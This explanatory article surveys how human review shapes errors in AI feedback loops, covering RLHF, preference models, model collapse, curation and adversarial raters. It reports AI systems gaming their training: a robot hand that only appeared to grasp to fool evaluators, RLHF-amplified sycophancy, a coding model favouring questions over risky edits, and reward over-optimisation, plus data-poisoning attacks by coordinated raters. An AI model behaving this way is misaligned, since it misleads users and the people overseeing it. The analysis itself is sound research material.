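# Human review and the amplification of errors in AI feedback loops

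## How AI feedback loops work and where people review them

An AI feedback loop is a process in which a system's output, once judged in some way, shapes what the system produces next. Such loops are now routine in AI development. Language models train on text that earlier models wrote, learn from people's ratings of their answers, revise their own drafts and write much of the code for their successors. A loop can improve a system round by round, but it can also make a small error or bias grow each time. The usual safeguard is to include a person in the process. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies the term "human-in-the-loop" to systems in which people guide the AI, correct its errors or make the final decision.

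Each pass through a loop, or round, has three steps. The system generates something, a person or a program judges it, and the verdict closes the loop by changing the system or the draft it is working on. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) take their definition from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. By this definition, a feedback loop exists when a system's output returns as an input to one of its components. Retraining on new data therefore creates a loop only if the system's decisions affected that data. For example, a lender's model is in a loop if it learns about repayment only from people who received loans, because the applicants it rejects never produce repayment records.

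### Four kinds of loop

The loops that matter here differ widely in pace, and pace sets how long a reviewer has before the next round begins.

The fastest feedback loop is revision within one task, where each round takes seconds or minutes. A model writes a draft, a critic (often the same model) lists its faults, and the model rewrites it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out that such revisions vanish when the task ends. An error in a revision loop therefore spoils one piece of work, unless something saves the error. Changes that an agent makes to its own prompts, tools and stored memory, however, accumulate indefinitely.

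Training on human ratings takes hours to weeks per round. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to score well on a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a typical contract with a data vendor, in which ratings arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks and the development team hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. The code-editor company Cursor runs the same kind of loop much faster, using its customers' reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that releasing a new version of the company's code-suggestion model and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

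Retraining on generated data usually takes months, the length of a full model generation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes one such loop involving the image generator Midjourney. A user types a prompt, gets four images, and asks for a larger version of one. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects only the enlarged images, and later models can train on it. In choosing a picture for themselves, users therefore also do curation, the selection of generated outputs for later training. Without such selection or human-made data to anchor it, repeated retraining can end in model collapse, a loss of quality or variety.

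AI doing AI research is the slowest loop to complete, though parts of it repeat daily. A round is complete only when the resulting model takes over its predecessor's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. Engineers direct and review that work, and an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it can merge. People still choose which problems to pursue, and Anthropic places a fully closed loop, in which models design and train their own successors, in the future.

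### The forms that human judgement takes

The simplest judgement is to accept or reject a single output. Cursor's suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the programmer either accepts a suggestion with a keystroke or ignores it. Jackson and colleagues show how these responses become a training signal. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which equals p − 0.25. Training on this reward therefore favours showing suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance and suppressing the rest. Whether the code is correct affects the reward only so far as it affects what programmers accept.

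Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons work similarly for chat answers. Other systems ask people to choose among several candidates, as Midjourney does, or to compare two. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example of training through comparisons. A simulated robot began by moving at random, and a person repeatedly watched two short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The algorithm fitted a reward function to those choices, trained the robot on it and then selected new comparisons where it was least certain. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, were enough to guide some 70 hours of simulated practice. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) recounts that early work on language models had people choose among four completions before the field moved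 to pairs. Rating forms often let people mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on scales of five or eight points. According to Lambert, developers have commonly reduced these grades to a win or loss before training.

A correction carries more information, because it shows where the fault lies. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, covers small edits that people make to an output and a standard scheme in which professional translators mark each faulty span with its type and severity. People also give feedback without meaning to. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor takes users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, during ordinary work and turns them into reward signals for training. To test whether the training had helped, the team measured how often Composer's edits stayed in the code and how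 often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) use nine dimensions to classify the kinds of feedback they found. They regard pairwise comparison, which dominates current practice, as a very limited way to communicate.

At the end of the process, a person may approve or reject a whole release. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that retrains on its own failures but needs a person to approve each new version. Its designers also used a separate, external model to diagnose failures, reasoning that a model that diagnosed itself would reinforce its own errors.

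These forms differ in how closely people review the output. Chen and colleagues distinguish a human in the loop, who reviews each change, from a human on the loop, who audits outcomes and controls deployment while a program makes the routine judgments. Nearly all the papers in their survey belong to the second group, so in most research on self-improving systems, people check the process more than they read its output.

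### The Bradley–Terry rule

To learn from choices, a developer needs some account of how choices relate to quality. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry rule. It supposes that each output has a hidden score r, higher for outputs that people like more, and that people choose between two outputs with some randomness:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 1 and B scores 0, people prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. With equal scores the choice is a coin toss. For K candidates the rule becomes

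P(choose k) = exp(r(k)) / [exp(r(1)) + … + exp(r(K))]

With two more candidates that also score 0, A's chance falls to 2.718 / 5.718, about 48%, and each of the other three has about a 17% chance. A is still 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as any one of the others. Ferbach and colleagues use this version to model a Midjourney user who picks one of four images, and *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) describes the rule as a common model of such curation. The rule also extends to full rankings, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes as a sequence of choices, first the best of K candidates, then the best of those left, and so on.

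The formula uses only the difference between scores. Outputs that score 101 and 100 produce the same 73% as outputs that score 1 and 0, so absolute quality can't be inferred from a record of choices. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in preference data is often incorrect. It only had to be better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may have been wrong.

The rule also simplifies human preferences by assigning each output one fixed score. Lambert and colleagues object that preferences drift over time and that it is debatable whether all of them can fit on a numerical scale. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) also cites a finding by Xu and Kankanhalli that when people nearly always prefer one option, small changes in the data can cause disproportionate changes in the rule's predictions for other comparisons.

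### Errors that persist and errors that grow

Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain a certain false claim. If the next version repeats the claim in 2% of its answers, the error persists. If the share rises to 2.4% and then to 2.9%, the loop amplifies the error by a factor of 1.2 per round. An error grows if this factor, called the loop gain, is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Feedback loops can amplify bias or reduce it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends content to 1,000 users from two groups. In one version, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. Over 10,000 steps, the less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89. In another version, the system initially underestimated one group's interest, but each recommendation produced new and accurate evidence about what users liked, so the loop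 removed the bias.

The effect of review on the gain is easiest to follow in a small model. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from measurements of any real system:

next error = g(1 − qd) × present error + s

Here g is the gain without review, and s is the amount of new error that each round adds. Coverage, q, is the share of the output that reviewers examine, and the detection rate, d, is the share of errors in that portion that they catch. Review removes a fraction qd of the current error, and the loop multiplies the rest by g.

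If g = 1.2, q = 0.5 and d = 0.6, reviewers look at half the output and catch 60% of the errors there, which removes 30% of all errors and lowers the gain from 1.2 to 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. Errors no longer compound, but new ones keep arriving, so the total settles where losses and arrivals balance, at s / (1 − 0.84), or 6.25 s. Without review, a loop that starts with no errors holds about 26 s after ten rounds and 187 s after twenty. Ten rounds take about two days in the loop that trains Composer, which can produce a new version every five hours, but years in a loop where each round is a new model generation.

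Review keeps the gain below 1 only if the share of output reviewed multiplied by the share of errors caught in it (qd) exceeds 1 − 1/g, where g is the gain without review. At g = 1.2 that threshold is one sixth, so reviewers who catch 60% of errors need to examine at least 28% of the output. At g = 2 they would need to examine more than 83%. Actual coverage can also be lower than recorded coverage. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) describes a self-improving software pipeline in which every change to the pipeline's rules had a named approver. Some of its acceptance checks still failed silently, typically on inputs with more than one item or with unexpected spaces and line endings.

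The model does not account for saturation. Errors cannot keep growing at a constant rate, because no more than 100% of answers can contain one, and Pagan and colleagues note that this limit can stabilise a loop that would otherwise be unstable. The model also assumes that a caught error leaves the loop, but that depends on what the update step does with the verdict. Cursor's training process at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls (malformed requests to read a file or run a command). Discarded examples earned no penalty, so training pushed Composer towards invalid calls on tasks where it would probably have failed. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

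### Why one detection rate is not enough

The largest simplification is using a single value of d. Reviewers catch some kinds of error almost every time and others never, and each kind follows its own equation. Suppose reviewers examine everything (q = 1), g is 1.2 and no new errors arrive. Of 100 initial errors, 95 are of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 5 are of a kind that they never catch. Average detection is 85.5%, which looks like more than enough.

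| Round | Errors of the kind reviewers catch (d = 0.9) | Errors of the kind nobody notices (d = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 6 | 17.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| 17 | 0 | 111 | 111 |

The total number of errors falls steeply for two rounds, and anyone tracking it would conclude that review was working. By then, reviewers cannot detect most of the remaining errors, so their average detection rate has dropped to about 14% even though their skill has not changed. From the third round, the total grows by nearly the full 20% per round.

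A detection rate can be negative in effect when reviewers prefer the error. Suppose a rare flaw raises an output's score by 1 under the Bradley–Terry rule, perhaps because it makes a wrong answer sound more confident, and people pick the better of two random outputs for the next round of training. A flawed output then beats a sound one 73% of the time instead of 50%, so the flaw becomes 1.46 times as common in the selected data. In the running model, with q and g both at 1, that corresponds to d = −0.46. If people choose among four outputs, the factor is 1.9 and d is −0.9. More coverage then increases the error, because each additional judgement favours the flaw. The standard real example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Lambert lists it among the rater biases that can easily pass into the finished model.

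Changing what reviewers can see may raise d again. In one of the 2017 experiments that OpenAI describes, a robot hand trained on human choices was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators could not judge depth from the video, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue, which solved that particular problem.

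Approving each update with a fixed test has the same problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a guarantee for one accepted update does not extend to a series of them. On a benchmark with a time limit, every accepted update can raise the measured score while lowering the true score, which is the score without the limit. The paper recommends occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time budget to expose losses that the routine test misses.

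Some errors are visible only across many conversations. Part of the coding model Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Training therefore led it to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and Jackson and colleagues write that its editing rate would have fallen sharply without a change. A clarifying question is often the right response, so a person reviewing one conversation at a time would have found little to object to. The team found the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

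## Retraining on a model's own output, with and without human selection

Loss of variety is another error that can't be detected from a single output, because each answer can be acceptable while the range of answers narrows. Retraining on generated data tends to cause this narrowing even when every step works as intended, so it helps to look first at a loop with no human review.

### Model collapse

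The simplest generative model is a bell curve, or Gaussian, which has only a mean and a variance. In each round the current model generates n numbers, and the next model is a new bell curve fitted to them. Numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance comes out too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. The next round starts from the reduced variance and loses the same fraction again:

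expected variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With n = 100, each round loses 1% of the variance, so 100 rounds leave 0.99^100, or about 37%. Each refit also moves the mean slightly at random. After 100 rounds, the mean's expected squared distance from its starting point is 63% of the original variance, which equals the variance lost.

Statisticians usually correct for the shrinkage by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. With the correction, the average variance over many runs stays constant, but only because a few runs with growing variance offset the many in which it shrinks. It shrinks in most runs because each round multiplies it by a random factor, and a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99%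 of the original. At n = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds with the correction and about 13% without it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also finds that biased estimation speeds up the decline.

Rare items disappear first. An expression that makes up 0.5% of a model's output has a 61% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. If it doesn't appear, neither the next model nor any later one can learn it. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare items early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. Finite samples are the main cause, but models also add errors by fitting the data imperfectly.

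The same team tested a small language model from Meta, OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it write an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later versions predicted real text less well and produced some passages that the first version would never have written. Given a text about medieval church towers, the first version continued with architecture, but the fifth generation moved on to translation into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly. Those runs also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

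The theorem assumes a fixed sample size, an unlimited number of rounds and training only on the previous model's output. The last assumption is the least realistic for large language models, because developers keep their old data when they train a new model.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, compared two ways of retraining models on their own output. Models degraded when each round's generated data replaced all earlier data, but they did not collapse when it was added to the original data and all earlier output.

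A model that estimates a single average shows why. Suppose the random error in one batch of data adds c to the model's squared error. With replacement, every round adds another c, for a total of 10c after ten rounds and 100c after a hundred. With accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/t of all the data in round t, so its random error moves the estimate 1/t as far and adds c/t² to the squared error. The total, c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), is 1.55c after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65c, even though the share of human data still shrinks towards zero.

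The theorem behind this result covers linear regression, which is very different from a language model. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that accumulation can fail in a pipeline that first selects which variables to use. If the selection step drops a variable that matters, accumulation comes too late to help.

By late 2026, researchers broadly agreed about the extreme case of training only on synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable in that case, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes continued training on human data as the standard remedy. Researchers still disagree about training on a mix of human and generated data. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to assume generated text replaces human text, since both accumulate on the internet. They add that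 test error appears to level off even when a developer can train on only a sample of the growing pool, though at the time nobody had proved that it must. In *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), Barzilai and Shamir prove that accumulation can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, and that some other models collapse severely despite it.

The dispute is partly over the word "collapse", which has no agreed definition among researchers, as *Model non-collapse* (2025) notes. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts a theorem on "strong model collapse", which says that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* points out that this theorem concerns a single round of training with some data from a bad source. The stalled improvement it describes is different from the compounding error that Shumailov and colleagues describe.

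The amount of human data needed to prevent collapse is also unsettled. For the basic task of estimating how often each of several items occurs, *Model non-collapse* proves that a constant share of real samples prevents collapse under every accepted definition. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a minimum weight for newly collected human data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that the effective amount required is larger than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that small fixed proportions are not enough. For language models, some researchers now look for collapse in individual skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) tracks how a model's skills change as it trains on its own instructions, then generates new training data aimed at its weaknesses.

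In the bell curve example, even a small constant share of reference data (data from outside the loop) keeps the expected variance from falling to zero, and a larger share preserves more of it. If on average 10 of every 100 numbers come from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its starting value. If the average is one in 100, it settles at about 66%.

Reference data also lowers the loop gain in the running model. If a share h of the training data is free of a certain error, the error's gain falls from g to g(1 − h). At g = 1.2, the gain drops below 1 once h exceeds one sixth, the same threshold as for the share of errors that reviewers remove. Unlike review, reference data also dilutes errors that nobody has noticed, if it does not contain them too. Web data is no longer certain to meet this condition. Ferbach and colleagues cite evidence that LAION-5B,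 a large image dataset collected from the web, already contains generated pictures.

### Choosing among several outputs

Much of the generated data online has passed through human hands, since people tend to post the outputs they like. Ferbach and colleagues therefore added curation to the loop. In each round, a person picks one of K outputs according to the Bradley–Terry rule, and the next model trains on the picks. When K is very large, the probability of each output x changes as follows:

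p(t+1)(x) = p(t)(x) × exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) in round t)

Here p(t)(x) is the probability that the model in round t produces x, and r(x) is the Bradley–Terry score of x. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the rule is often written p(t+1) ∝ p(t)·exp(r).

Suppose a model writes half its answers in a confident style and half in a cautious one, and people score the confident style 0.2 higher. In a direct comparison, they would choose it only 55% of the time. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(0.2), or about 1.22. After ten rounds the odds are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, which is a split of 88:12. After twenty rounds the split is 98:2. The change is slower when people choose among fewer answers. After ten rounds, the split is about 82:18 with four answers to choose from and about 73:27 with two.

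Ferbach and colleagues prove that this process raises the average of exp(r) in every round, by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of exp(r)) / exp(highest possible r)

The gain depends on how much the outputs differ in score, so it shrinks as selection reduces those differences. In the long run, the variance in score vanishes and the model produces only outputs with the highest score. Outputs that tie for the top score keep their relative frequencies, so some variety can survive. However, selection cannot add anything the first model could not produce. If none of that model's possible answers to a question was correct, selecting among them will never produce a correct one.

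RLHF usually penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. Ferbach and colleagues also show that, for large K, t rounds of curation are equivalent to RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each round.

Mixing reference data into every round keeps the model within a fixed distance of that data, although the average score still ends up higher than in the reference data. The proof that the distance stays limited requires curated outputs to make up less than 1/K of the training mix, or under a quarter when people choose among four images. In the example of the two styles, using the original 50:50 data for half of every round's training would hold the split at about 55:45 indefinitely.

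The researchers illustrated the theory with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used a classifier's scores in place of human preferences. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures and was then trained on 2,500 of them, chosen by simulating human selection with those scores. When the score was the probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds.

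The next experiment, which was closer to ordinary quality control, scored each picture by the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because some were easier for the classifier to recognise than others. A reviewer who keeps only clear, typical examples could cause the same bias without preferring any subject. When the training mix was two parts real photographs to one part selected pictures, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average score rose before levelling off.

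These theorems assume a model that can represent any distribution and fits its training data perfectly, as though each round supplied unlimited samples. They also assume that everyone shares one fixed scoring rule with an upper limit. Language models and their users meet none of these conditions exactly. People disagree, and their tastes can shift as they see more AI output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds such shifts to the mathematics. The people who choose may also be unrepresentative. Ferbach and colleagues point to a public dataset of rated images whose documentation warns that the raters came mostly from rich, Western countries. The direction of the effect probably carries over to language models, since training on selected text makes similar text more likely, but the speed and the final state may differ.

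### Accepting or rejecting each output

Retraining works differently when a reviewer accepts or rejects outputs one at a time. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, using linear regression, where the model tries to recover a set of true coefficients from noisy data. The reviewer has a best estimate of those coefficients, with a margin of uncertainty around it, and accepts any data point that fits within that margin. The margin is wide enough to include the true coefficients, but the estimate may be wrong, and its distance from the true coefficients is the reviewer's bias.

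In one round of retraining, filtering reduces the next model's random error by discarding extreme outputs. If the judge is biased, filtering also adds systematic error, because it discards more outputs on one side of the truth than on the other. Filtering helps when it removes more random error than it adds systematic error. Yi and colleagues prove that, with an accurate judge and enough accepted samples, the retrained model can beat the original model trained on real data. The improvement comes from the judge's knowledge, which reaches the model through the judge's choices of which outputs to accept.

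Over many rounds, the judge's bias outweighs the initial improvement. In an invented example, the true average of some quantity is 0, and outputs scatter around the model's estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The judge accepts everything between −1 and 2, a range that contains the truth but has a midpoint of 0.5. If the first model's estimate is −0.4 and samples are unlimited, the next estimate is 0.03, which is nearly perfect. The following three are 0.25, 0.36 and 0.42, and the series settles at 0.5, further from the truth than the first estimate.

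Yi and colleagues prove, for the general case, that the model converges to the centre of the judge's belief if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter judge speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the model converges. An unbiased judge leads the model to the truth, and a badly biased one can make it worse than it was at the start. The paper's appendix also covers one-sided filters, in the simpler case of estimating an average. If the judge rejects only values that are too high, the estimate has no midpoint to settle on and drifts downwards without limit. A reviewer who rejects text answers for being too short, but never for being too long, may cause a similar drift.

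Human selection can therefore stop model collapse without stopping errors from accumulating. Without review, the model drifts randomly, but when a human judge selects its outputs, each round of retraining moves it further towards the judge's views, both correct and mistaken.

The researchers then tried the method on generators of handwritten digits. They trained a first model on only 500 real images and retrained it for 40 rounds, each time keeping the 10% of generated images per digit that a separate program rated most realistic. Without this filter, the images degraded severely. The best model trained with the filter scored 21.17 on FID, which measures distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. However, the filtering program behind the best results had itself been trained on all 60,000 images. When the program was trained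 on fewer images, the generator's results plateaued early or got worse.

A similar test used SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, and XSUM, a set of news articles with short summaries. The model was first trained on an eighth of the real data. It then summarised the training articles, and a program kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the reference summaries. Over 15 rounds the test score rose and then levelled off, whereas without the filter it fluctuated around its starting value. Because the filter compared every output with a reference answer, it was close to ideal review. Neither experiment used human judges, although the theory allows for them.

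The convergence theorem also assumes that one correct set of coefficients exists and that the model has the right form to find it. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single "true model" of natural language. A language model may converge to the judge's standards in the areas the judge examines and behave unpredictably elsewhere.

Which examples are best to keep depends on how good their source is. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, analyse an imperfect selector who filters examples by difficulty and correctness. Keeping the hard examples works best when the selector is excellent and the source is strong, but keeping the easy ones works best when the source is weak, as a model retraining on its own flawed output may be. They also find conditions in which training on all the data diverges while training on selected data stays stable.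 The proofs are for a simple two-category classifier.

To connect this to language models, Dohmatob and colleagues collected results from other papers on AIME, an American mathematics contest. Training on 1,000 examples chosen from a pool of 59,000 gave a score of 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the whole pool. On the hardest questions, the score was 28.4% after training on 1,000 examples and 64.9% after training on a million. The datasets differ in origin as well as size, and each result comes from one round of training, so they provide little evidence about long loops. They suggest that a small, well-chosen set can raise the average score but do worse than a larger set on the hardest questions.

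### Raters who want the model to fail

The results so far assume that raters want good outputs. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. They extend the model of Ferbach and colleagues to a mixture of honest and malicious raters. The average honest score still increases if the two groups' scores tend to rise and fall together, but this increase is no longer guaranteed if the scores move in opposite directions.

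The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their numbers. In the earlier example of two writing styles, suppose that 80% of raters are honest and choose the confident style 55% of the time, while the other 20% are malicious and choose the cautious style 70% of the time. Together they choose the confident style in 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50% of cases. The malicious raters have cancelled the honest raters' preference, and would reverse it if their bias were slightly stronger.

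Wei and Zhang tested attacks on CIFAR-10, with simulated users who preferred some classes of picture to others. The attack switched the preferred picture in the 20% of comparisons where this would do the most damage. Over repeated rounds, the generator ended up producing mostly the classes that users liked least. Switching the same share of comparisons at random did less harm, and the model still produced a reasonable number of pictures from the favourite classes. At least in this setting, careless raters are therefore less dangerous than coordinated ones.

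The attack changed how often each class appeared without significantly reducing the quality of individual pictures. Adding real photographs limited the drift by pulling the output back towards the mix of classes in the real data, but it did not move the output towards what users wanted, because reference data contains no information about users' preferences. Another possible defence is to remove raters who make unusual choices, but Wei and Zhang warn that this may also silence honest minorities, and they designed their attack to avoid looking unusual.

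The theory assumes that each round of training finds the best possible fit. The experiments also assume that the attacker knows what fraction of the bad choices will reach the training data, which real attackers would rarely know. The paper includes no tests on language models. Developers who train on choices from an open platform are still vulnerable, since they cannot easily tell who is choosing or why.

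### Several models training on each other's output

Honest curation can also backfire when models train on each other's output. The web mixes the output of many models, and some developers deliberately train on text from a competitor's model. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* studies two models that each train on real data, their own output and the other's output. Each model has its own users, who have their own preferences.

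In one experiment, researchers trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one with simulated users who liked warm colours and the other with simulated users who liked cool colours. Each round used 8,000 images per model, half real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the first model's data, which raised its curated share from 50% to 60%. Its users' average score improved when at most 30% of its generated images came from the other model. In a setting with a larger share, where much of the added data reflected the taste of the other model's users, the same increase in curation lowered the score.

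Curation can also backfire when curators' tastes don't conflict. For example, a caption writer and an image generator might learn from each other. Suppose curation raises the captions' accuracy by 1 point in each round but lowers their level of detail by 1 point. Half of any loss of detail returns through the images in the next round, so the loss builds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 points. If every point of lost detail lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, the final change in accuracy is 1 − 1.6, or −0.6 points, even though each curator's choice improved accuracy at the time. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* gives a mathematical example with the same reversal.

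The paper also tested two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. One summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts. In an extreme version of the test, each trained only on data generated by the other. Curation made the summariser better at summarising short texts and the paraphraser better at paraphrasing long articles. It hardly changed their performance on the kind of text users would want each model for.

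Real data again stabilises the pair, which settles into a single stable state if the share of real data in both models' training exceeds a threshold. The gap between their final scores and those of models trained only on real data then grows at most in proportion to the share of generated data. The proofs assume a bowl-shaped training objective with a single lowest point, which neural networks do not have. The experiments with image generators suggest that the reversal does not depend on that assumption, but they used only two models and simulated users. Nobody has measured the effect among commercial language models.

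Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, extend the analysis to any number of models, without human curation. They give each model a local amplification factor, which measures how strongly retraining magnifies a disturbance in the generated data it receives. In a ring of two models that take generated data only from each other, the loop gain per round is the square root of the product of their factors. If the factors are 1.5 and 0.6, the product is 0.9 and disturbances fade, although the first model magnifies them. If the second factor rises to 0.8, the product is 1.2 and stability is no longer guaranteed, even if the first developer reviews its own data as carefully as before.

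Sharing data also makes models more alike. Wei and colleagues derive a bound for the case where every model takes generated data equally from all the models in a network, uses as much generated data as real data, and fits the mixture perfectly. The variance between the models' outputs is then at most a quarter of the variance between their real datasets. In tests with four image generators, denser connections generally reduced the differences faster. A developer who checks for lost variety by comparing its model's output with that of competitors may therefore find close agreement when all the models have lost the same things.

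## How human ratings become a reward, and how training enlarges raters' biases

In the loops described so far, people picked the outputs that went into training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs far fewer judgements, because a reward model fitted to a sample of human comparisons scores nearly everything the language model writes during training. A program that imitates human raters therefore does most of the reviewing. Errors can enter if the reward model predicts raters' preferences incorrectly or if those preferences are themselves mistaken.

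### The steps of RLHF

Developers usually start from a model already trained on example answers. It writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a rater picks the one they prefer. The developers then train a reward model to give scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry rule. If raters choose one answer over another 62% of the time, the best-fitting difference in score is log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5.

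In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is reliable only for text similar to what raters saw, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt x, they try to maximise

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y, π₀ is the starting model and π is the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over answers from π, and it is zero if nothing has changed. β sets the strength of optimisation. A larger β weakens the KL penalty and lets π move further from π₀ to gain reward.

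This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(β r) over the starting model's answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 4. The rule for repeated curation has the same form, so one RLHF run at β = 10 moves a model as far as ten rounds of the idealised selection that Ferbach and colleagues analysed. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

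### Reward over-optimisation

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) summarises research showing that training against a reward model at first improves answers by human standards but eventually makes them worse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes how Gao and colleagues measured this effect, called reward over-optimisation, in experiments. They used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the true standard and trained a language model against another reward model that only approximated it. The language model's score from the approximate reward model kept rising after its score from the gold model had begun to fall.

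The exact solution shows how a rare mistake can come to dominate a model's answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a particular kind of nonsense that the reward model scores 5 points above everything else. Training raises the share of these answers from 0.1% to 13% at β = 1, and to 96% at β = 2. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons would contain only about two of them, so raters would have little chance to teach the reward model that they are bad.

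### How a small preference becomes a large change

A reward model that reproduced raters' choices perfectly would still pass on their biases. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how much training enlarges these biases in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

Take any measurable behaviour g, such as whether an answer agrees with the user (1 if it does, 0 if it does not). Training changes its average by

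change in g = Cov(g, exp(β r)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. The behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to have a higher exponentiated reward, and less common if they tend to have a lower one. In principle, then, a developer can predict the direction of the change before training begins, using only the starting model and the reward model.

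When optimisation is weak, the result for a yes-or-no behaviour is simpler still. If the starting model shows the behaviour in a share p of its answers, then

change in share ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the behaviour − mean reward without it)

Only the gap in mean reward decides the direction.

Suppose a model agrees with users' false beliefs 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one. A reward model would learn this gap from raters who preferred the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β), which raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 41% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 4. The raters' preference is the same in both cases, but at β = 4 the model agrees more often than the 62% of comparisons in which raters preferred agreement.

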